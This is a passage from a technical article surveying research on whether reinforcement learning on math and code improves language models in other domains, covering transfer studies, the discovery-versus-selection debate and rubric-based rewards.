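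The 20 models differed in many ways besides the training method, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same set of about 47,000 math problems. The RL copy was rewarded only for correct final answers, while the SFT copies imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. The RL copy's scores on the math and non-reasoning benchmarks were as follows.

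| Benchmark | Group | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Math | 13.0 | 55.7 | 328% |
| AIME 2025 | Math | 9.3 | 38.0 | 309% |
| MATH-500 | Math | 60.4 | 87.8 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | Math | 27.9 | 33.8 | 21% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | Non-reasoning | 10.0 | 28.2 | 182% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | Non-reasoning | 67.7 | 74.0 | 9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Non-reasoning | 69.2 | 70.0 | 1% |
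| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | Non-reasoning | 35.7 | 40.7 | 14% |

The average relative gain is 175.9% for math and 51.6% for the non-reasoning group, so the index is 100 × 51.6 / 175.9 = 29.3. Most of this apparent transfer comes from the CoQA benchmark, without which the index falls to about 5. A 14-billion-parameter model that scores only 10% on questions about a supplied passage is probably failing to answer in the expected format, and almost any post-training would help with that.

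The index for the other reasoning group also depends mostly on one benchmark. It is about 84 when calculated from the published scores (the paper gives 79.6), but only 15 without the planning benchmark, where the RL copy's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The SFT copies rose to about 69 on that benchmark, so the gain wasn't specific to RL. The RL copy did improve on science questions, from 42.6 to 57.7, and on programming, from 29.7 to 40.6.

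The index divides by the math gain, so it is also unreliable when a model has learned little math. One SFT copy, which improved only modestly at math, has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning even though it got worse at programming.

The difference between RL and SFT is more convincing than the index. The SFT copy that learned from long chains of thought did nearly as well at math as the RL copy, but its instruction-following score fell from 69.2 to 42.3 and its HaluEval score from 35.7 to 2.3, while RL caused no such drops. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes this difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it wrote itself, rather than to RL in general. On-policy training transferred better even when the training signal was supervised. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), which used the same base model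 and a similar setup, reports only weak transfer from math to non-reasoning tasks under both RL and SFT, though RL left the model with more even skills.

### Starting from a model that can already reason

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *Breaking Barriers*, probably in part because of the model they started with. It had 1.5 billion weights and had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it had less to gain from any kind of RL. They trained three copies, each on 40,000 problems from one domain: math, code, or "knowledge-intensive" questions from other subjects. They tested all three on 16 benchmarks, including some in law, finance and medicine.

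The math copy gained 3.1 percentage points on math and lost 1.8 on everything else. It improved at code, so the losses came from the knowledge-intensive benchmarks. The code copy also did worse on those benchmarks. Hu and colleagues argue that gains carry over between subjects with similar patterns of reasoning and fade when the pattern changes. Solving math and code problems takes exact steps that lead to a definite result, while a legal or medical question may require a model to weigh loosely connected facts.

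The third copy fits this account less well. After training on knowledge-intensive questions, it got better at math but worse at the knowledge-intensive benchmarks. Hu and colleagues suggest that less structured reasoning includes structured reasoning as a component, and that the knowledge-intensive subjects have little in common with one another. The second suggestion matters more for forecasts, because if training on one set of professional questions doesn't help with another, developers would need separate training for many kinds of professional work.

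The losses didn't occur in every model either. When the team repeated the math training with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model gained 6.5 points on math and 1.4 points elsewhere, and the 1.4-point gain was statistically significant. In both models, the gap between the change in math scores and the change elsewhere was about five points. This gap widened during training, then leveled off after roughly one pass through the data.

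Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with the models their developers had started from. On average, RL raised scores by 2.9 points in the domains it covered and lowered them by 3.2 points outside those domains. Results varied widely, and eight of the 18 models got worse in their own training domain. Of two models made by the same method, the one with 7 billion weights lost 23 points outside its training domain, while the one with 14 billion gained 24. Some scores were also implausibly low. One finance model fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe, so blind guessing would get about a third right. Changes at that level probably reflect answer formats more than medical reasoning. The single-domain training runs are therefore better evidence.

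### Which domains gain from training elsewhere

Training on domains other than math and code may also transfer. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled GURU, a set of 92,000 automatically checkable problems in six domains: math, code, science, logic puzzles, "simulation" (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about data tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. The table gives the 7B model's gains over its base, in percentage points.

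| Trained on | Math | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

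The model's math scores improved whichever domain it trained on, and science questions helped almost as much as math problems. Logic scores, by contrast, rose 25.4 points after training on logic puzzles but at most 4.4 points after training on any other single domain. The base model scored 4.1% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house. Logic training raised that to 42.2%, while no other single domain raised it above 4.7%. The 32B model showed much the same pattern.

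Cheng and colleagues suggest that because pretraining included so much math, code and science, RL in almost any domain brings out the base model's existing skills in those subjects, whereas unfamiliar tasks require training of their own. This would weaken a forecast that relies on math and code training to improve everything else, because math was the subject that gained most easily from training in other domains.

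The small numbers in the table are weak evidence. The team used at most 200 questions per benchmark, and only one benchmark each for science and simulation, so a gain of two or three points in those columns could easily be chance. The team also reported each run at the point where its average score on these same tests was highest, which slightly inflates all the results.

One side experiment by Cheng and colleagues bears on the runway forecast's need for ever harder problems. They trained the 7B model on either their full math set or a harder selection from it. The model trained on the harder selection scored higher on the 2024 AIME (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, an easy programming benchmark (73.1% against 82.3%). Scores on a harder programming benchmark barely differed. This was one comparison on one small model, but it suggests that choosing problems to improve math results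 can worsen results in other domains.

Training on all six domains together (the bottom row of the table) came within two points of the best single-domain result in every column and beat it in three. This is encouraging for extending training to more domains, although the mixed run had six times as many problems to learn from. A 32B model trained on the full GURU set scored 45% on zebra puzzles. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a math-focused model built from the same base, scored under 1% on the puzzles but well above the GURU model on the AIME.

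In Cheng and colleagues' results, adding training domains mostly helped in the added domains and didn't clearly help with tasks outside all six. They tested the latter on two held-out benchmarks, the instruction-following test IFEval and a broad test called LiveBench. Their 7B model scored slightly below a rival, General-Reasoner, on both. Their 32B model led on LiveBench, by 34.3% to 28.8%, but tied for first on IFEval.

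Other groups have also found uneven transfer. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) reports that transfer among six domains "varies sharply by source". Transfer also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on the same math data changed the performance of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 in opposite directions on many other tasks.

### Training on games and on conversation

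If math performance improves so easily with other training, math may not be the best source of general skill. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) tested video games as an alternative. They converted hundreds of game tasks into grids of text characters and used RL to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, on 100 of them. For comparison, they trained a second copy on 100 math problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three copies on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs.

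| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.0% |
| 100 programming problems | 59.0% |
| 100 math problems | 62.3% |
| 100 game tasks | 63.5% |

The copy trained on games scored 1.2 points higher than the copy trained on math, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts for random variation in the choice of problems and answers but not in training, since each kind of training was run only once. The ranking also depends on the length limit, which was about 32,000 tokens per answer for these scores. The math copy came first with a limit of about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, and at 16,000 the difference was too small to tell which was better.

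Some of the improvement may come from finishing more answers within the 32,000-token limit. The original model hit the limit on 23% of its answers, compared with 7% for the game-trained copy. The math and programming copies also hit it less often than the original. A model that wastes fewer tokens will score higher on almost any test with a length limit. This counts as transfer, but it isn't a deeper ability to reason.

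The game training also did not measurably improve results on harder, more practical work. Accuracy on recent math competitions stayed at 78%. The score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, and on a subset of the harder SWE-Bench Pro it rose from 8.0% to 8.9%, but neither change was statistically clear. The result is only weak evidence that games are better training than math, and is interesting mainly because a completely different kind of practice worked about as well.

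None of these tests involves much open-ended work. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide the best controlled evidence on such work. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, one on math problems with an answer checker and another on ordinary chat requests with rewards from a reward model. The table gives scores on one math benchmark, one programming benchmark and two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a fixed older model.

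| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math with a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Math training raised AlpacaEval scores less than half as much as chat training did, and Arena-Hard scores about 70% as much. Chat training improved math almost as much as math training did, except on the hardest competition problems. This agrees with the GURU results, in which math improved whichever domain the model was trained on.

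The chat gains from math training are probably inflated. The starting model had no post-training, and its score of 4.3% suggests that it could hardly hold a conversation, so some of the gain may come from learning to behave like an assistant. The advantage of chat training could also be inflated if the reward model and the LLM judge give higher scores to the same style of answer. That advantage remained after an adjustment for length and formatting on Arena-Hard, but the answers judged were short single replies, very different from a report or a research plan.

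### Why the results seem to conflict

The transfer ratio from the earlier toy calculation makes the studies easier to compare. The ratios below use published scores from runs that trained on math alone, with gains in percentage points.

| Study and starting model | Tested on | Gain on math | Gain on other tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, 4B base model | Chat | 7.4 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
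| Huan and colleagues, 14B base model | Other reasoning | 26.2 | 20.8 | 0.8 |
| Huan and colleagues, 14B base model | Non-reasoning tasks | 26.2 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Hu and colleagues, 3B instruction-trained model | Code and knowledge | 6.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 7B base model | Five other domains | 17.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, 1.5B reasoning model | Code and knowledge | 3.1 | −1.8 | −0.6 |

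The 4.3 ratio is a poor basis for a forecast because it comes from a model that could barely chat and learned to do so while practicing math. The two highest ratios come from base models with very low starting scores on some of the tests, and the lowest comes from a model that had already learned to reason. Differences between the starting models may therefore explain as much of the disagreement between results as anything about math does. If so, the lower ratios are more relevant to frontier models, which have had extensive post-training and already know how to answer in the right format.

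The research groups also differ on what counts as a distant domain. Hu and colleagues treat code as close to math and law as far from it. Huan and colleagues put programming and medical exam questions in one category, whose good average hides a weak result in medicine, where the exam score rose by only 2.6 points. All six GURU domains consist of questions with a definite answer, and Reasoning Gym consists of puzzles. A forecaster interested in legal briefs or research plans would consider nearly all of these tasks close to math.

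The papers also make different comparisons. Huan and colleagues mainly compare RL with SFT, and RL does much better because SFT did so much harm. Hu and colleagues compare RL's results inside and outside the trained domain, and find the results outside it disappointing. Both findings can be true of the same model, because RL on math can do less harm than SFT and still do little to improve performance in medicine.

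### Larger models

Two 2026 studies from Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, used much bigger models. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 software tasks written by experts. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the model's work passed, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before.

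Scores rose on all six outside benchmarks tested. SWE-Bench Pro went from 60.1% to 64.8%, and DeepSWE, which involves building larger new features, from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, where a model builds a complete system over several hours, much longer than any training task, successes rose from one in 20 to five in 20.

These results all show transfer between coding tasks, but what the model learned may be more general. The original model usually failed by a small margin, and its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the target tests. In the transcripts that Mehta and colleagues read, the trained model was better at keeping track of every requirement and at testing its work against the request rather than against its own code. The same habits could help an assistant that drafts contracts.

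In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion weights on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. After training, the model also ran formal tests on its code in nearly twice as many attempts as before.

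This is the clearest case of transfer between different kinds of professional work, but it has some weaknesses as evidence for the forecasts. Before the RL, the model also learned by imitating another model's work, so the transfer can't be attributed to RL alone. The transfer was from office work to code, while the forecasts depend on transfer from code to office work. The two domains were also similar, since both required long sequences of actions with tools and produced results that a program could check. And the company behind both studies has a commercial interest in showing that small sets of expert-written tasks can produce large improvements.

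### What these experiments can't show

Most of the models in the controlled studies have between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and the training runs are very small. Yin and colleagues' model learned from about 60,000 graded answers, roughly 1% of the number in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, which was itself small by later standards. Larger models might transfer more, because they have more knowledge for RL to draw on. The limited evidence so far doesn't support that. The 32B GURU model transferred about as unevenly as the 7B one, and Hu and colleagues found that larger versions of the same models gained more in the trained domain than outside it. But neither comparison included a model close to the size of a frontier model.

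Narrow training data could matter just as much. A model that sees only 100 programming problems, or only competition math, can improve by learning tricks that work nowhere else. Frontier developers train on many kinds of task at once, which might lead a model to learn more general habits. The GURU results on unseen tasks offer only slight support for this idea, but six domains of short questions are a poor approximation of a frontier developer's training mix.

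These experiments mostly measure how much a model gains in other domains from its first serious RL training. Frontier models have already had that training, so a runway forecast also depends on how much the next tenfold increase in math and code training would add to other work, which the experiments hardly measure. Two results bear on this, and neither is encouraging. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between math and everything else widened during training. Yin and colleagues found that General-Reasoner, which had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions as their own models, was no better at chat than the copy they trained on math.

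To test transfer directly, researchers would take a model with full post-training, increase its RL on math and code several-fold while keeping the rest of its training fixed, and have experts grade its essays, legal analyses and research plans before and after. Only a few developers have the compute to do this at the scale the forecasts are about.

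## Why training in one domain can help or harm another

Researchers have two main explanations for what RL does to a model. One is discovery, in which RL teaches the model new ways of reasoning that it may then use in other domains. The other is selection, in which the model could already reason in those ways after pretraining, and RL makes it use the successful ones more often. If RL mostly selects, training on math helps with a legal question only when the ways of reasoning that work in math also work in law, and it can do harm when they don't.

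A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in practice researchers call an ability "new" if the original model doesn't show it in a very large number of attempts. That is why so much of the dispute is about Pass@N.

### What the original model can already solve

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a team led from Tsinghua University compared open models before and after reinforcement learning (RL). The RL versions did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them in math, programming and visual reasoning when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a math benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

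A made-up case shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Its Pass@1 is 5%, but its Pass@256 is almost 100%. If RL makes it solve 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never, Pass@1 rises to 60% and Pass@256 falls to 60%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, since AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000. The team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems the base model had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one derivation was sound. The team also found that the base model assigned high probability to the RL model's answers, but checked this on only two problems.

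Unlike RL, training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions produced a model that solved more problems than its base model whether it had few attempts at each problem or many. The team concluded that RL as then practiced doesn't add new reasoning patterns, but left open whether more training or better exploration would.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a similar result from ordinary RLVR, which lowered average Pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models. Their method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied RL. The teacher's solutions gave RL some successes to reinforce. But some of the new ideas presumably came from the teacher, so this is weak evidence that RL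 can discover new ideas.

The best evidence for discovery comes from an experiment without a teacher. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no solutions could be in the pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, and ordinary RL made no progress. The team then rewarded the model for the share of test cases each program passed, and after this warm-up went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, before its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

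After 12,800 failures in a row, the model's average success rate is unlikely to be above about 0.02%, which is too low to be useful. A defender of the selection account could still argue that the solution may have been in the model all along, at a probability too low to measure.

Skills learned this way may not transfer to very different problems. In a separate set of tasks about simulating bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that RL-trained models could handle harder variants and combinations of trained skills, but remained weak when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach. Results were worse on *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier math benchmark by some of the same researchers. RL improved individual skills, but the models usually failed to combine them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

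Models do sometimes combine skills successfully. Park, Kaur and Arora studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their RL-trained models reused parts of solutions in games with more numbers and in arrangements they hadn't seen.

### A test with only two strategies

It is hard to know which strategies a model learned in pretraining. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) avoids this problem by using an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic, in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers. In some problems, the model has to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to do by working forward. In others, it is given the result and has to find the starting number, which is easiest to do by working backward.

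The researchers used SFT on problems of two to five steps to teach copies of a small model forward reasoning, backward reasoning or both. They then trained the copies with RL on either similar or longer problems. The table gives accuracy on problems of six to nine steps.

| Strategies taught | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
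| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Before RL, the copy that could use both strategies chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of RL, it learned to match the strategy to the problem. The other copies never learned the strategy they lacked. RL did improve the backward-only copy's use of the strategy it had, raising its accuracy on starting-number problems from 38.9% to 96.0%, but only when it trained on the longer problems.

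So training can also make a model better at a method it already knows, a third possibility between discovery and selection. This gives developers another reason to keep finding harder problems. The model had only 1.5 billion weights and the runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, so a larger model might have found the missing strategy.

### The same math training, two different models

Selection could explain why transfer varies so much between models. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 math problems, taken from Huan and colleagues' work. Each run lasted 200 steps and used about 1.6 million graded answers. These are some of the scores before and after training.

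| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
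| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside math, although a few of the changes were tiny. The two models are hard to compare because Qwen started as a base model, while Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions. Gemma also improved little at math, so it had less to transfer.

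Some losses look like bad habits rather than lost knowledge. In one ToolUse example, Qwen made the correct tool call both before and after training, but after training it also generated the rest of the exchange and repeated the call. The grader marked the answer wrong.

To see whether Qwen's reasoning had changed, the team sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. Another language model sorted the answers by "route", the main idea used to reach the result. The average number of distinct routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the selection account predicts. Yet 12.7% of the answers after training used a route absent from all 16 earlier answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 original answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 later ones used binary search, a faster method.

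That 12.7% may not represent anything new. A route that the original model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of 16 answers. A second batch of 16 answers from the original model would also use some routes missing from the first, so it would be a useful comparison, but the team doesn't report one.

Pass@N also rose on some tests and fell on others. On BoxNet, a planning task about moving boxes to their targets, Qwen's Pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. Gemma's rose from 16% to 30%, even though its Pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. On AIME 2024, Qwen's Pass@1024 fell from 90% to 83%, and on AIME 2025 it rose from 77% to 83%. Each AIME change amounts to two questions out of 30, and for three of those four questions the change depends on only one to three correct answers, so both could easily be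 chance.

Training can also make a model lose a good method within the domain it is trained on. The team trained another copy of Qwen on the math problems plus 5,000 programming problems, and its Pass@1 on CodeContests rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. But the new copy failed every time on one problem that the original model had solved in 375 of 1,024 attempts. All its programs were too slow, whereas the original had often found a fast solution, in at least one case by sorting the numbers first.

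### A theorem about choosing strategies

In the Berkeley team's mathematical model, a language model reasons by picking a strategy and then using it to write an answer. RL on math changes how likely it is to pick each strategy. The more similarly the language model represents a new task and the training problems, the more this change carries over to that task.

For a new task, take each strategy and add up the task's similarity to every training problem on which that strategy works. Let S be the set of strategies with the highest total, V the set that works on the new task, and P₀ the original model's probabilities. The main theorem in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* gives the probability of picking a strategy that works once training is complete:

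P_RL(V) = P₀(S and V) / P₀(S)

Here "S and V" means the strategies in both sets. RL eliminates every strategy outside S and leaves the rest in their original proportions.

Suppose the original model picks among three strategies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and math training keeps only the first two. Those two add up to 0.8, so their new probabilities are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the third falls to zero. The effect on another task depends on which strategies that task needs.

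| Strategies that work on the task | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| The second or third | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Only the third | 0.2 | 0 |

The model was equally good at the top two tasks before training, but the same training improved its performance on one and worsened it on the other. On the bottom task, Pass@1024 fell from almost 100% to zero.

Pass@N can also rise without the model learning a new strategy. Suppose that before training, the only strategy that works has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and belongs to a group of strategies with a combined probability of 1 in 100. If training makes the model use only that group, without changing the strategies' relative probabilities, the working strategy's probability rises to 1 in 100 and Pass@1024 rises from about 10% to almost 100%. The improvement on BoxNet therefore doesn't prove that the model discovered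 a new strategy.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The strategies form a fixed, finite list, and the original model gives each of them some probability. This rules out discovery from the start, so the theorem can't settle the dispute.
- The model's internal representation of each problem stays fixed, whereas real RL can change it.
- The representations of the training problems are orthogonal, meaning that they don't overlap at all. The proof also extends to a weaker condition, linear independence, but that still requires at least as many dimensions as there are training problems.
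- Training continues until nothing changes, with an almost negligible penalty for drifting from the original model. After 200 steps, an unsupported strategy may be rare without having disappeared.

To predict scores from the result, the team also assumes that the model gets no better or worse at carrying out a strategy on the new task. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found large improvements in this ability, though on tasks close to the training problems. Nobody can list a real model's strategies in advance, so the theorem is better for explaining results afterwards than for predicting which skills will suffer.

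### Why RL tends to forget less than SFT

The same reasoning explains why SFT often does more damage. RL rewards any strategy that reaches the right answer, while SFT reinforces only the one in the example. If every example in the three-strategy case used the second strategy, SFT would push its probability towards 1 and that of the model's most likely strategy towards 0. When the Berkeley team used SFT to train Gemma and Qwen on a larger Qwen model's math solutions, Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside math and Qwen on ten. Qwen may have lost less because the examples were closer to its own reasoning.

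Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how far training moves a model, using a quantity called KL divergence. If p is the original distribution over strategies and q the new one, then

D(q‖p) = Σ q(z) log(q(z)/p(z))

summed over the strategies z. In the example, RL's result has a divergence of 0.22 and SFT's has 1.20. The researchers proved, in a simplified setting, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the solution with the smallest divergence from the starting model, among all those that always succeed.

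They then trained a model with 3 billion weights on math, science questions and tool use. RL left the model's other skills almost unchanged, while SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks only by damaging those other skills. Divergence on the new task, measured with p and q swapped, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, and 96% in a toy experiment with images.

Learning from its own answers protected the model from forgetting. When it imitated its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, it forgot about as little as under full RL. In the toy experiment, SFT on examples chosen to minimize the divergence did even better than RL. We don't know whether any of this holds at the size of frontier models. Forecasts of broad progress also assume that training in one domain improves skills in others, but a model that stays close to its starting point keeps its skill at writing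 without necessarily improving it.

### From puzzles to mathematics

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) looked for the specific habits that transfer. They trained a 7-billion-weight model, which could already follow instructions, on four kinds of logic puzzle and no math problems. The model first learned to imitate correct solutions by a DeepSeek reasoning model, then was trained with RL. They tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 very hard math problems.

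| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 1.5% | 16% |
| SFT on puzzles | 2.7% | 23% |
| SFT, then ordinary RL | 2.8% | 29% |
| SFT, then RL with a novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36% |

The team trained a classifier to sort the steps in the model's reasoning into nine kinds, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis and backtracking. On the math problems, the original model almost never hypothesized or backtracked, but it did both after SFT on puzzles. Ordinary RL then increased the longest unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking from 3.2 steps to 6.6, but cut hypothesizing by 70% and backtracking by 80%.

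The model probably stopped looking for alternatives because it had become good at the puzzles. Once its first approach usually worked, looking for another was wasted effort. On harder problems the first approach often fails, and a model that doesn't try another gets stuck. The novelty bonus counters this by giving extra reward to correct solutions with steps the model would have been unlikely to produce before RL. It restored backtracking to its earlier level and hypothesizing to about 60% of its earlier level.

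This analysis adds a plausible mechanism for both help and harm, but there is little evidence for it. The model with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary RL model didn't, and the ordinary model solved nine that the model with the bonus didn't. Chance would produce a difference that large fairly often. Of the 24 successful attempts at those 16 problems, only three contained the step sequences that the team associated with recovering from a wrong turn.

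The original model had already learned plenty of math, and the DeepSeek teacher probably owed much of its reasoning style to RL on math. On the easier AIME 2025, imitating the teacher's puzzle solutions raised Pass@32 from 34.0% to 73.1%, and RL added less than four points. A good deal of the transfer therefore came from learning to reason like the teacher.

### What this means for writing and judgment

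None of these experiments graded an essay or a research plan, so their implications for such work are predictions. On the selection account, math and code training should help a model plan its writing and check drafts against the instructions, if it already knows how but does so too rarely. The training should hurt when the work requires trying several openings or keeping two readings of a text in mind, because math rewards choosing one approach and following it to the end. The gains should also level off once the model reliably uses its best existing methods.

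Editors could test this by comparing the best of 100 essays a model wrote before RL with the best of 100 it wrote after. If RL only makes the model more likely to use reasoning it was already capable of, the average essay may improve, but the best one shouldn't. The best essay should improve too if the model learns new ways of reasoning during RL that carry over to writing.

The discovery account allows for larger gains, but in its best example, Sun and colleagues needed a program that could give partial credit to failed attempts. Doing the same for essays would require someone to build a grader that can give them partial credit, which would be domain expansion rather than transfer from math or code.

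Math training could also improve a model's judgment by teaching it to check claims more carefully, or harm it by teaching it to settle on an answer too soon. The Berkeley team's results include limited evidence of harm on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot invented content. After math training, Qwen's score fell from 35.8% to 29.1%, and Gemma's from 61.2% to 60.2%. One question asked which of two magazines started first, and the background text dated *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844–1846. The original Qwen model rejected the false answer that *First for Women* came first, but the math-trained one accepted it.

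## Rewards for work that has no automatic check

Math training doesn't reliably improve a model's legal analysis or essays, so developers also try to train models on such work directly. When no program can grade the answers, they use an LLM judge. In the simplest setup, the judge reads the prompt and an answer and gives a score from 1 to 10. It has no set criteria, so it has to infer what a good answer needs and may apply different standards to different answers. LLM judges also have known biases, such as favoring long answers and answers like their own.

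A rubric narrows the judge's task. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to education and defines a rubric as an explicit set of criteria that a grader can check separately. Researchers first used rubrics mainly to evaluate models. A rubric reward uses the same checklist as the training signal.

### How a checklist becomes a reward

Suppose a model has to explain a lease to a tenant. Training on this prompt takes six steps:

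1. An expert or a language model writes criteria. Here there are three: the answer gives the correct notice period, says who pays for repairs, and stays under 200 words.
2. The same writer gives each criterion a weight, here 5, 3 and 2.
3. The model in training writes a group of answers.
4. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or unmet in each answer.
5. A program adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets and divides by the total weight.
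6. The training algorithm compares the scores within the group and updates the model, as in RLVR.

If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, the reward for an answer with k criteria is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Suppose the model writes four answers, which score 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, and the middle two have no effect. None of the four meets every criterion, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given them all zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

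RLVR is the special case of this formula with a single criterion, checked by a program instead of an LLM judge. In the general case, the judge can be wrong about any criterion, and the criteria can leave out something important.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this formula on medical and science questions. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer is that a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, but that only about 150 should be given in the first four hours, for safety. The rubric has seven criteria. The two "essential" ones, doing the calculation and recommending the safe dose, each have a weight of 1.0 in training. Three "important" criteria have a weight of 0.7 each, an optional one has 0.3, and one about a common mistake has 0.8.

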